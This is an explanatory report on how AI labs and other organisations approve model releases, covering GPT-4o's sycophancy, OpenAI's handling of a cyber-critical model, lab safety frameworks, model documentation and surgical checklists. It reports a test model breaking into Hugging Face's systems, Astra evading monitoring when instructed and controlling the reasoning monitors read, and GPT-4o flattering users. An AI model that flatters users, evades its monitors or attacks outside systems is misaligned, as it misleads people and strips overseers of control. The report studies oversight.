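The user test was also badly suited to detecting this fault, because people often enjoy flattery and a test of whether they like a model will tend to favour a flattering one. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The new training signal also came from user ratings, so the test partly repeated the measure that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI gave the least weight to the testers, who were the only source of evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

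OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early and give more weight to hands-on testing. The most important promise was to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions even when user tests look good, because this addresses the release decision itself. OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to be uneasy, or how uneasy. It also did not name who made the original decision. Its post uses "we" throughout, so an outsider cannot tell who answered to whom.

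The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because it covers only severe harm in the three areas. OpenAI had issued its current version on April 15, nine days before the rollout began. The company was treating the update as fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra

The framework did apply to GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that the model, still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had reached it. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. The Next Web suggested in *OpenAI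 is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed development because of what its own AI could do.

An incident earlier that summer also contributed to the slowdown. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the incident and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down, and said the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28.

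Four days later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. It is unclear how long the rating delayed the launch, because none of these posts gives OpenAI's original launch date.

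The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards then had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and before deployment. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and had described in detail only what High models needed. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. When Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the revision in August, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, and Astra already seemed to be at or near the Critical threshold.

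So OpenAI had to work out what a Critical model needed while it was building one. Whether it followed the rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If the duty began on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, then pausing only part of the work fell short, unless the stricter requirements it announced that day already amounted to a Critical standard. If it began when OpenAI confirmed the rating, there was little left to halt, because the company had by then judged the safeguards adequate. The framework does not specify when the duty begins, and the people who had to follow it were also the ones interpreting it.

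The framework also let leadership decide which work could continue, when to restart the large training run and how much risk to accept at launch. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers instructed it to, and that it was better than the previous model at controlling the reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall, meaning more likely to stay within the limits people had set for it, and released it. The framework permits this kind of trade-off but doesn't specify how to make it. OpenAI also chose to limit access, though it could have met the same general requirement with different safeguards.

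The four posts include a good deal about Astra but very little about who argued for what. None of them reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether leadership followed its advice, or whether the board committee looked at the decision.

Astra is nevertheless better evidence than a file full of approvals that a gate can change a decision. OpenAI stopped work that was already under way, and by its own account the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It is harder to tell how much of this the framework caused. The two-week training pause followed the break-in, and a company whose model had just attacked another firm would probably have tightened security without any written thresholds. The threshold's effect was clearest on August 7, when OpenAI paused some work and added monitoring because of a test result, without a new accident.

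After the launch, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of this type continues. This follows from the Hugging Face incident, since an approval requirement at release cannot stop a model from doing damage while its developers are still testing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

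### Whether staff can object

The GPT-4o testers' doubts reached the people deciding on release because the testers were willing to voice them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both try to protect people who raise concerns. OpenAI allows any employee to report possible violations of its framework or problems with how the company applies it, and promises to investigate. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one person to send them to, and updates the board quarterly. It also promises not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

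These channels suit someone who has seen a rule broken better than a tester who thinks a model meets every rule and still isn't ready, because the tester has no violation to report. The tester has to be able to disagree with managers as part of their normal work, and an event in October 2026 raised doubts about how easy this is at OpenAI.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak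 was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they worried communications about the dismissals had made people at the company less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the same message to an outside evaluator could both break a confidentiality policy and be a useful warning. An outsider cannot judge whether dismissal was reasonable without seeing the messages and the policy. Neither account shows that leadership ignored a warning about a particular model.

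The approval process, though, depends a great deal on why the remaining staff think the three lost their jobs. Suppose a tester at OpenAI has a vague feeling that something is wrong with the next model. The tester has no reason to keep quiet if he or she thinks the three lost their jobs for mishandling secrets, but may never report the doubt if he or she thinks it was for being difficult about safety. The effect would be hard to detect later, because the file would show no objections to the model.

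### Rules that the labs can rewrite

One objection to all these frameworks is that the companies wrote them and can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

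Anthropic did retain commitments to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. But Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen, and neither covers a close race with less careful rivals, which is the case people worry about most.

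The rewrite also came at an awkward time, two weeks after Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automated AI research. The company had made smaller changes at awkward times before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

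Anthropic gave a reason each time. It said the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests, and that the threats the security standard addressed did not depend much on the few employees capable of stealing a model. For the February rewrite, it argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

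That argument may be correct, but nobody has tested it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is weak evidence against it, since the company slowed down on its own for several weeks and still released the model. But a delay of a few weeks is far less damaging to a lab than an open-ended pause, so the episode is little evidence of whether a lab could withstand one. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that same month that its most capable models would need no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

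OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, and find that it will not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would again decide whether it had met them.

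Some revisions have made the rules stricter. Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews only in April 2026, and OpenAI extended its security and monitoring requirements for training after the Hugging Face incident. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, as Axios noted, and a company held to its 2023 understanding of AI would have missed some of the dangers it found later. Thresholds have also proved hard to define. Anthropic has clarified or revised its definition of automated AI research twice since the February rewrite, because readers and staff kept finding cases that the wording did not handle well.

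Frequent revision is a poor reason to dismiss a framework. Who approves a change matters more, as does whether a finished model's release depends on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes every version with a list of what changed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore approve both a release and the rule change that permits it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks, which they still write themselves.

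A lab could answer much of the objection by applying any loosened rule only to models whose training began after the change. It would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for a few months or ask the board for a written exception. Neither company's policy includes such a commitment.

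## Model documentation: what gets written and who uses it

Executives at the frontier labs use reports written by their staff to decide whether to release a model, and the lender's head of consumer lending also knows the credit model mainly from its documents. A model card describes one model, often in a page or two, and a datasheet describes a dataset. A system card is a much longer report that a developer publishes with a major model.

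Such a document could help a developer notice a problem while writing it, lead an approver to change a decision after reading it, or keep someone who picks up the model later from misusing it. Researchers have measured in detail how many of these documents exist and how completely they are filled in, but have run very few tests of whether they have any of these effects.

### A model card for the lender

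Margaret Mitchell and colleagues' original template has nine sections. Here they are for the lender's credit model, with invented figures.

| Section | What the lender writes | What it should help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, by the credit modelling team; estimates the chance of default within a year | Which version the sign-off covers, and whom to ask about it |
| Intended use | Personal loans up to $20,000 for people who have borrowed before | Whether the planned launch matches what the engineers tested |
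| Factors | Age, income and borrowing history | Which groups need their own test results |
| Metrics | Predicted against actual defaults; share of good borrowers the model would refuse at a 5% cut-off | Whether the tests measured the errors that matter |
| Evaluation data | 20,000 past loans kept out of training, 120 of them to students | Whether the test borrowers resemble the people about to apply |
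| Training data | 80,000 loans from the past five years; nothing on applicants whom staff refused | Whether the lender may use the data, and whom the model has never seen |
| Quantitative analyses | All borrowers: 3.2% predicted to default, 3.3% did. Students: 3.0% predicted, 7.5% did | Whether to hold the release or leave out a group |
| Ethical considerations | A wrongly refused applicant may turn to a costlier lender; anyone refused can ask for a human review | Whether the remaining harm is tolerable, and who handles complaints |
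| Caveats and recommendations | Staff, not the model, should decide on students | What conditions to attach to the approval |

The approver learns most by comparing the card's rows with each other and with the launch plan. The card limits the model to people who have borrowed before, and only 120 of the test loans went to students, so the planned student campaign doesn't fit the card.

Caveats can be too vague to use. Suppose the engineers had written, "The model may perform less well on groups that are underrepresented in the training data." That is true of almost every model, so the head of consumer lending can't act on it. A more useful caveat would be: "Do not let the model decide on students. Of the 120 students in the test, 9 defaulted, but the model predicted 3.6. Send their applications to staff until we have tested the model on 1,000 student loans." The head can make this a condition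 of approval, an auditor can check whether the lender kept to it, and a court could later read it as proof of what the lender knew.

The 7.5% figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine defaults. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 14%. Even the low end is above the predicted 3%, which justifies keeping students out, but the range is too wide for setting an interest rate. With 1,000 student loans and the same share of defaults, the interval would shrink to roughly 6% to 9%. The card should give the counts as well as the percentages, because an approver who sees only the percentages cannot tell how reliable they are.

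Most cards leave the reader to decide whether a result is good enough. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a card that includes a rule for when a system may be released. The card is designed for systems built on language models in high-stakes work, and the paper applies it in criminal justice. A team using the card scores the system's output from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, using a second AI model, human reviewers or both. It may release the system only if the average score reaches an overall threshold and the score on every dimension reaches a separate minimum.

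The separate minimums matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. A tool that summarises court files might score 0.65 for accuracy, 0.95 for completeness and 0.95 for clarity. Its average of 0.85 would pass an overall threshold of 0.80, but the tool would fail if the team had also required at least 0.90 for accuracy. The lender could similarly require predicted and actual default rates to differ by no more than one percentage point in every group it advertises to, which the model would miss by a wide margin for students.

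The team that wants to release the system still chooses the thresholds, and could choose low ones. Komarla and Szymanski require the team to write down each choice with its reasons, and to issue a new version of the card every time it revises and retests the system. If the team lowers the accuracy minimum after a disappointing test, anyone who compares the two versions can see the change.

### Datasheets and system cards

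The datasheet takes its name from electronics, where even a resistor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) sets out questions for dataset creators, grouped by stage of the dataset's lifecycle.

Questions on motivation come first and cover why somebody created the data and who paid for it. The answers help a reader judge whether data gathered for one purpose will serve another. Questions on composition cover what each record represents and what is missing, so engineers can learn who is absent from a model's training data. At the lender, that would be everyone its staff refused. Questions on collection cover how the creators obtained the data and whether people consented, which a lawyer needs to know to decide whether the use is lawful.

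The next group covers cleaning and labelling. If the lender counted a loan as a default after 60 days without payment until 2023, and after 90 days since then, the model was trained on two definitions of default. The engineers may need to relabel the older loans. A section on uses lists purposes the data suit and purposes to avoid. The questions on distribution and maintenance cover who may receive the data and who corrects errors, so that a team can decide whether to keep relying on the data.

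System cards have no standard template, and those from frontier labs can be hundreds of pages long. They usually start with how the company trained the model and what it can do. Results on dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, determine which safeguards the company's own framework requires. Tests of those safeguards are relevant to deciding whether to release the model to everyone or only to selected users. Sections on behaviour, such as how often the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, should help customers decide how much to let it do unsupervised. Many cards also report tests by outside organisations, which help readers judge how far to trust the company's own tests.

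One person can rarely answer all these questions, because the knowledge is spread across different people. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides templates to meet the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act and divides the work among three teams. The data team documents where the data came from and how the team labelled it. The model team documents training and performance, and the application team documents intended use, limitations and how people interact with the product. The application document has to refer to the documents for the models and data the application uses.

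With these templates, the lender's application team would record the student campaign and link to a data document that shows almost no students. Somebody would still have to read both documents and notice the conflict, and no template can make that the job of someone with the authority to hold the launch.

### How complete the documents are

Most of the measurements come from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, where a model's card appears on its web page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models there and found that 67% had a card. The median card had 238 words, about half a page. A few very long cards, including one of 2.8 million words, raised the average to 436 words. The shortest card had 11 characters.

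A third of the models on Hugging Face have no card, but many models there are experiments that few people will ever use. Popular models are better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found cards for all but two of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

The cards' omissions are a bigger concern. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers most often left out environmental impact, evaluation and limitations, and most reliably filled in the training section. Developers can describe training from memory, without running another test or admitting a weakness, but approvers most need the sections on evaluation and limitations.

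*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a more favourable result on evaluation. More than 90% of the 100 cards it sampled included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned uses the model was not suitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability (how a person can make sense of the model's outputs). The two results on evaluation can both be right, because the Atlas sample was far smaller and more recent, and a card can give an accuracy score without describing the test well enough for anyone to judge it.

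Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 75% of their 500 cards. They also searched the cards for words associated with particular risks, and found terms related to information security for 288 models and terms related to harmful bias for 183. This is a lenient test, since a card containing the sentence "we did not assess bias" would pass. How much a card covered risk depended largely on which company wrote it. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain more of these terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation among the 500 cards.

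These figures cover only public documents. A company's internal file may be much fuller, and the lender would have no reason to post its credit model on Hugging Face. Still, the public cards show what developers write when nobody has to approve the result, and they are often the only documentation another company has when it decides whether to build on the model.

### Effects on the writer

Supporters of model cards hope that the sections on ethics and limitations will make developers consider issues they would otherwise skip. But developers who write the card the night before launch have little time to act on any problems they notice. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) presents DocML, a tool that adds the card to the notebook software where data scientists build their models. It prompts them to fill in missing sections as they work and links parts of the card to the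 code they describe.

The researchers tested DocML in a controlled lab experiment, giving one group the tool and the other ordinary notebook software. Each participant received two notebooks with incomplete, low-quality model cards and had to choose a model, change a model and update the documentation. The researchers concluded that DocML could improve documentation quality over the long term.

The researchers acknowledged that the experiment could not properly test whether prompts make developers more reflective. They had just reminded both groups about model cards, so even the people without DocML were already thinking about the subject. The researchers would have preferred to observe developers at work over a long period. A lab task also has no launch date or manager waiting for the model, and those pressures are the most likely reason a developer would click past a prompt.

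Language models can now write model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes two tools. One rearranges an existing card into Mitchell's template, and the other, MCGenie, writes a new card from a model's files and any research paper about it. In a test on 48 models that already had good cards, 54% of the cards MCGenie wrote were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. Some mistakes were speculation, and others were statements that the cited source did not support.

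The 48 models were an easy test for MCGenie, because Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular of some 944,000 models and kept only those with long, detailed cards in English, among other conditions. MCGenie also did much better when it had a paper to draw on. The models that most need a card often have neither a paper nor good notes, so MCGenie would probably do worse on them. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, though.

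MCGenie's model cards differed most from human-written ones in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Better language models may close this gap too, and a capable one could well identify risks that a hurried engineer would miss. But if the section was meant to make the engineer think, a good machine-written caveat defeats that purpose by letting the engineer submit the card without considering the problem.

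Automation also removes a useful clue for approvers. When the lender's engineers leave the caveats blank, the head of consumer lending can see that they probably haven't thought about them, and can send the card back. If the card instead has a fluent paragraph about underrepresented groups, the approver can't tell whether an engineer spent a week on it or never read it. Toma and colleagues' rearranging tool handles this better because it has instructions to write "Not available" wherever the original card lacks the information.

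The lender could have a language model fill in the version number, training data and test results, which someone can check against the files. The engineers would write the intended use and caveats themselves. They could then use the language model to generate questions about their draft, such as why only 120 of the test loans went to students. No published experiment seems to have compared this arrangement with a fully automatic card, so we can only guess whether it would preserve the reflection that comes from writing a card by hand. It is also unclear how much reflection there is to preserve, since many human writers leave out the limitations.

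### Effects on later users

There is somewhat better evidence that documents help people who come to a dataset or model later. In one experiment for her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Karen Boyd (2020) asked 23 engineers to think aloud while they solved a machine-learning task using a dataset with deliberate ethical problems. The eleven who also had a datasheet consulted it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one.

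This is encouraging, though the experiment was small and the engineers knew a researcher was listening. The datasheet also came from someone with no stake in the data, and a company's own datasheet might play down the same problems or omit them. Ethics staff at technology companies have found that noticing a problem is only the first step towards fixing it.

In a field test, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then tracked their downloads. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads. People may have trusted the documented models more or found them easier to use.

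However, downloads are a poor measure of whether a card improves decisions, because a good card should put some people off. If the lender published its model with an honest card, a student-loan company that read it would look elsewhere, and downloads would fall. The download figures would look the same whether the 42 cards attracted suitable users, unsuitable ones or both. The result does give developers a selfish reason to write cards, but it also gives them a reason to make those cards read like advertisements.

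In this test, adding detailed cards was associated with more downloads, while Chae and colleagues found no link between a model's popularity and the amount of risk information in its card. These findings are compatible because Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to models that had little or no card, whereas nearly all of Chae and colleagues' 500 models already had one. Users may care whether they can work out how to run a model and pay little attention to the safety information in its card.

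### Effects on approvers

The most important reader for sign-off is the person who can refuse the release, but this is the reader we have the least evidence about. None of the three studies (Boyd's experiment, the DocML study, and the download test) involved an approver. A simple, direct test would be to give a few dozen approvers the same faulty model, half with a vague caveat and half with a specific one, and count how many in each group hold the release.

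The wider research has the same gap. For *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) screened more than 2,000 publications and kept 44 studies of practical ways to build responsible AI into the running of machine-learning systems. Many of the studies proposed documentation formats, audit trails or automatic gates that block models that lack the required evidence. Far fewer tested them in realistic working conditions or as part of an organisation's decision-making.

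Ahlawat and colleagues heard that senior leaders at some technology companies question the measurements that product teams submit. At banks, independent validators work from a model's documentation as part of their job. A document is more likely to matter when, as in these cases, a particular person has to read it and can send it back.

### Cards for open-weight models

An approver who uses someone else's model depends on documents that they cannot send back for revision. This is common with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Suppose the lender downloads one to answer borrowers' questions and trains it further on call-centre transcripts. Its card includes a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". The approver needs to know what kind of content, how hard someone has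 to try to get it, and whether the extra training will weaken the safeguards.

Chae and colleagues argue that current cards do not serve people in this position. Many safety sections give only general disclaimers and do not describe the developer's tests or the failures it saw. Cards also rarely explain how other models shaped the one they document. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote or have another model grade its answers, so a systematic error or a tendency to refuse certain questions may have come from a model that the card never mentions.

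Documentation gets worse as people build on each other's models. Laufer and colleagues traced families of models on Hugging Face, including one with 146 descendants of a single IBM model over five generations. In general, model cards became shorter from parent to child and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. People who adopt a late descendant therefore often have the least documentation, even though their model has been modified the most.

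Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that lists the other models and synthetic data used to build a model, gives the source of its safety training and reports tests that others can repeat. They also want standard acceptable-use policies, with licences that make them binding. Only 21% of the 500 models had an acceptable-use policy in their documentation. Widely used open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights without restricting how people use the model, so a separate policy that forbids some uses may have no legal force.

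The licence part of the proposal may matter more than the new card, because developers who already leave the limitations section blank could do the same with a section on the model's ancestry. Chae and colleagues conclude that something has to enforce minimum disclosure. Their evidence comes from the cards and licences, so it shows what is missing, but not whether the people who approve products built on open-weight models would read the extra information or act on it.

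### System cards that come after the release

A customer can also lack a system card because the developer published it late or not at all. In early February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, and published its system card about three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public that March, describing it as experimental, and published its model card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July and a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

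A late model card mostly hurts outsiders. A software company that built Gemini 2.5 Pro into a product in the model's first week had to approve that product without Google's account of the model's risks, and researchers could not question Google's reasoning until people were already using the model. Google's executives may have had a complete internal report when they approved the release, so the late card does not prove that the company skipped its tests or that they decided without the results.

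Timing also affects what gets written. A company that must publish before launch has a reason to fix a weak test first, because the document could reveal the weakness and embarrass the company. People writing after launch already know what the company decided and are under some pressure to make the document agree with that decision. For the most powerful models, California's SB 53 now removes much of the discretion over timing. Since January 2026, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, and a system card can serve as that report.

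### The US rule for clinical software

US federal health regulators went further than California by prescribing what the card must contain. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In January 2024, ONC published a rule revising the requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (ONC, 2024).

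From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. One such tool is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that the list included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the agency called the list a "model card".

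The requirement will have lasted just under two years. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the agency then called itself, proposed broadly deregulating the certification programme. The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reported that the agency justified removing the model card partly on the grounds that it had not been shown to be clinically useful. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, was milder overall. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counted 14 of 60 certification criteria removed, whereas the proposal would have removed 34. But the final rule still dropped the model card and the duty to manage risks, effective December 28, 2026.

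According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards were meant for the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and look after safety, rather than for clinicians treating patients.

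The commenters make a good case that hospital AI committees, rather than doctors, should read the cards. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a sepsis alert's training data and cannot switch the alert off for the whole hospital, but the committee can refuse to install it. How often doctors open the cards is therefore weak evidence of whether the cards improve approvals. However, the commenters' argument is only about who should read the cards. Figures on how many committees have read them, or have rejected a tool because of one, would be much stronger evidence. The agency had less than two years to find out, and it repealed the rule without an answer.

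From December 28, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on such a clause. A small rural hospital that buys the same software has less bargaining power and may not have an AI committee to read what it gets.

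## Checklists, approval boards and signatures: the measured effects

US regulators dropped the model card for clinical software without finding out whether hospital committees used it. The effects of checklists, approval boards and signatures are better studied, but most of the research comes from operating rooms, ordinary software delivery and psychology experiments.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

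In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, tested a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Staff go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour. Others require staff to talk to each other, with everyone giving their name and role and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raising their concerns about the patient.

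Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, and the hospitals received much more than the checklist. Each had a local project leader, management support and a full-time data collector. The researchers also visited every site and, before the checklist started, told the local leaders where care was falling short.

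It is unclear why the patients did better. Staff took all six tracked safety measures for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the figure was 94% both times. The new team briefings may have helped there, though the researchers could not measure how well staff carried them out. Staff may also have worked better because they knew they were being watched, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not explain the improvement, but the teams without an observer also filled in data sheets for the study.

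### The rollout in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months of operations afterwards.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
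|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in a WHO pilot | 101, under a reporting mandate |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from 20% lower odds to 3% higher odds, so the result was consistent with a modest benefit but not with one close to the halving in the pilot. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

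Differences between the patients explain some of the gap. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were on outpatients, compared with about 10% in the pilot, and a fifth were eye procedures, so fewer patients were in danger to begin with. In the pilot's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. But complications in those hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and Ontario had no similar drop. Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than the pilot's direct follow-up and may have missed some improvement.

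Ontario's staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. From July 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist ran an article headlined *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became mandatory, staff completed it fully for only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell sharply for patients with a complete checklist and did not fall for the others. Staff may have skipped items in the most desperate emergencies, whose patients were most likely to die anyway, so this difference doesn't prove that proper use saves lives.

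Training may also explain the difference in results. Ontario required no formal team training, whereas the studies with large effects, apart from the WHO pilot, had either trained teams extensively or used a much longer checklist that covered care up to discharge. Still, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort alongside the checklist.

The early results may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied itself and only those six had published, medical journals would have reported only improvements. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an example of how selective reporting could mislead. In one US study, infections after colorectal surgery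 fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the infection rate for all operations fell only from 3.13% to 2.96%.

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomised trial had shown the checklist to work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues published such a trial in 2015, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

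The checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly, but Ontario's experience suggests that ordering hospitals to report its use doesn't ensure proper use. Completion rates there were 98% or higher, with almost no measurable change in outcomes. This is a concern for organisations that count completed checklists as evidence that their model reviews work.

### What carries over to releasing a model

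Staff who release credit models get less practice with a checklist than surgical teams do, and they learn much more slowly whether it works. Surgical teams do similar work several times a day, most items on their checklist have a known right answer, and researchers can count complications within 30 days. A company may release a new credit model once a year, each launch raises different problems, and a bad loan takes months to default.

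The factual items should carry over best. At the lender, asking "Is the cut-off in the launch plan the one we tested?" resembles checking the patient's identity. It takes a minute and would have caught the change from 5% to 3%. "Have you considered fairness?" is a less useful check because an engineer can truthfully answer yes after thinking about it for ten seconds.

The spoken briefing may be worth copying too. If the product manager had to say aloud, "We're advertising to students", an engineer in the room would probably object.

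### Fairness checklists for AI

AI practitioners have mixed feelings about checklists. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) used interviews and workshops to design a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The checklist covers a system from the first idea to maintenance after launch.

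Some of the practitioners hoped that a checklist would make it easier to object. Raising a fairness problem often meant holding up the product, and people worried about their careers. One asked how to give everybody a "big red button" without getting them labelled troublemakers. Another pointed to accessibility, where teams used to ship products despite known problems, but those problems "definitely block shipping" since the company introduced formal checks.

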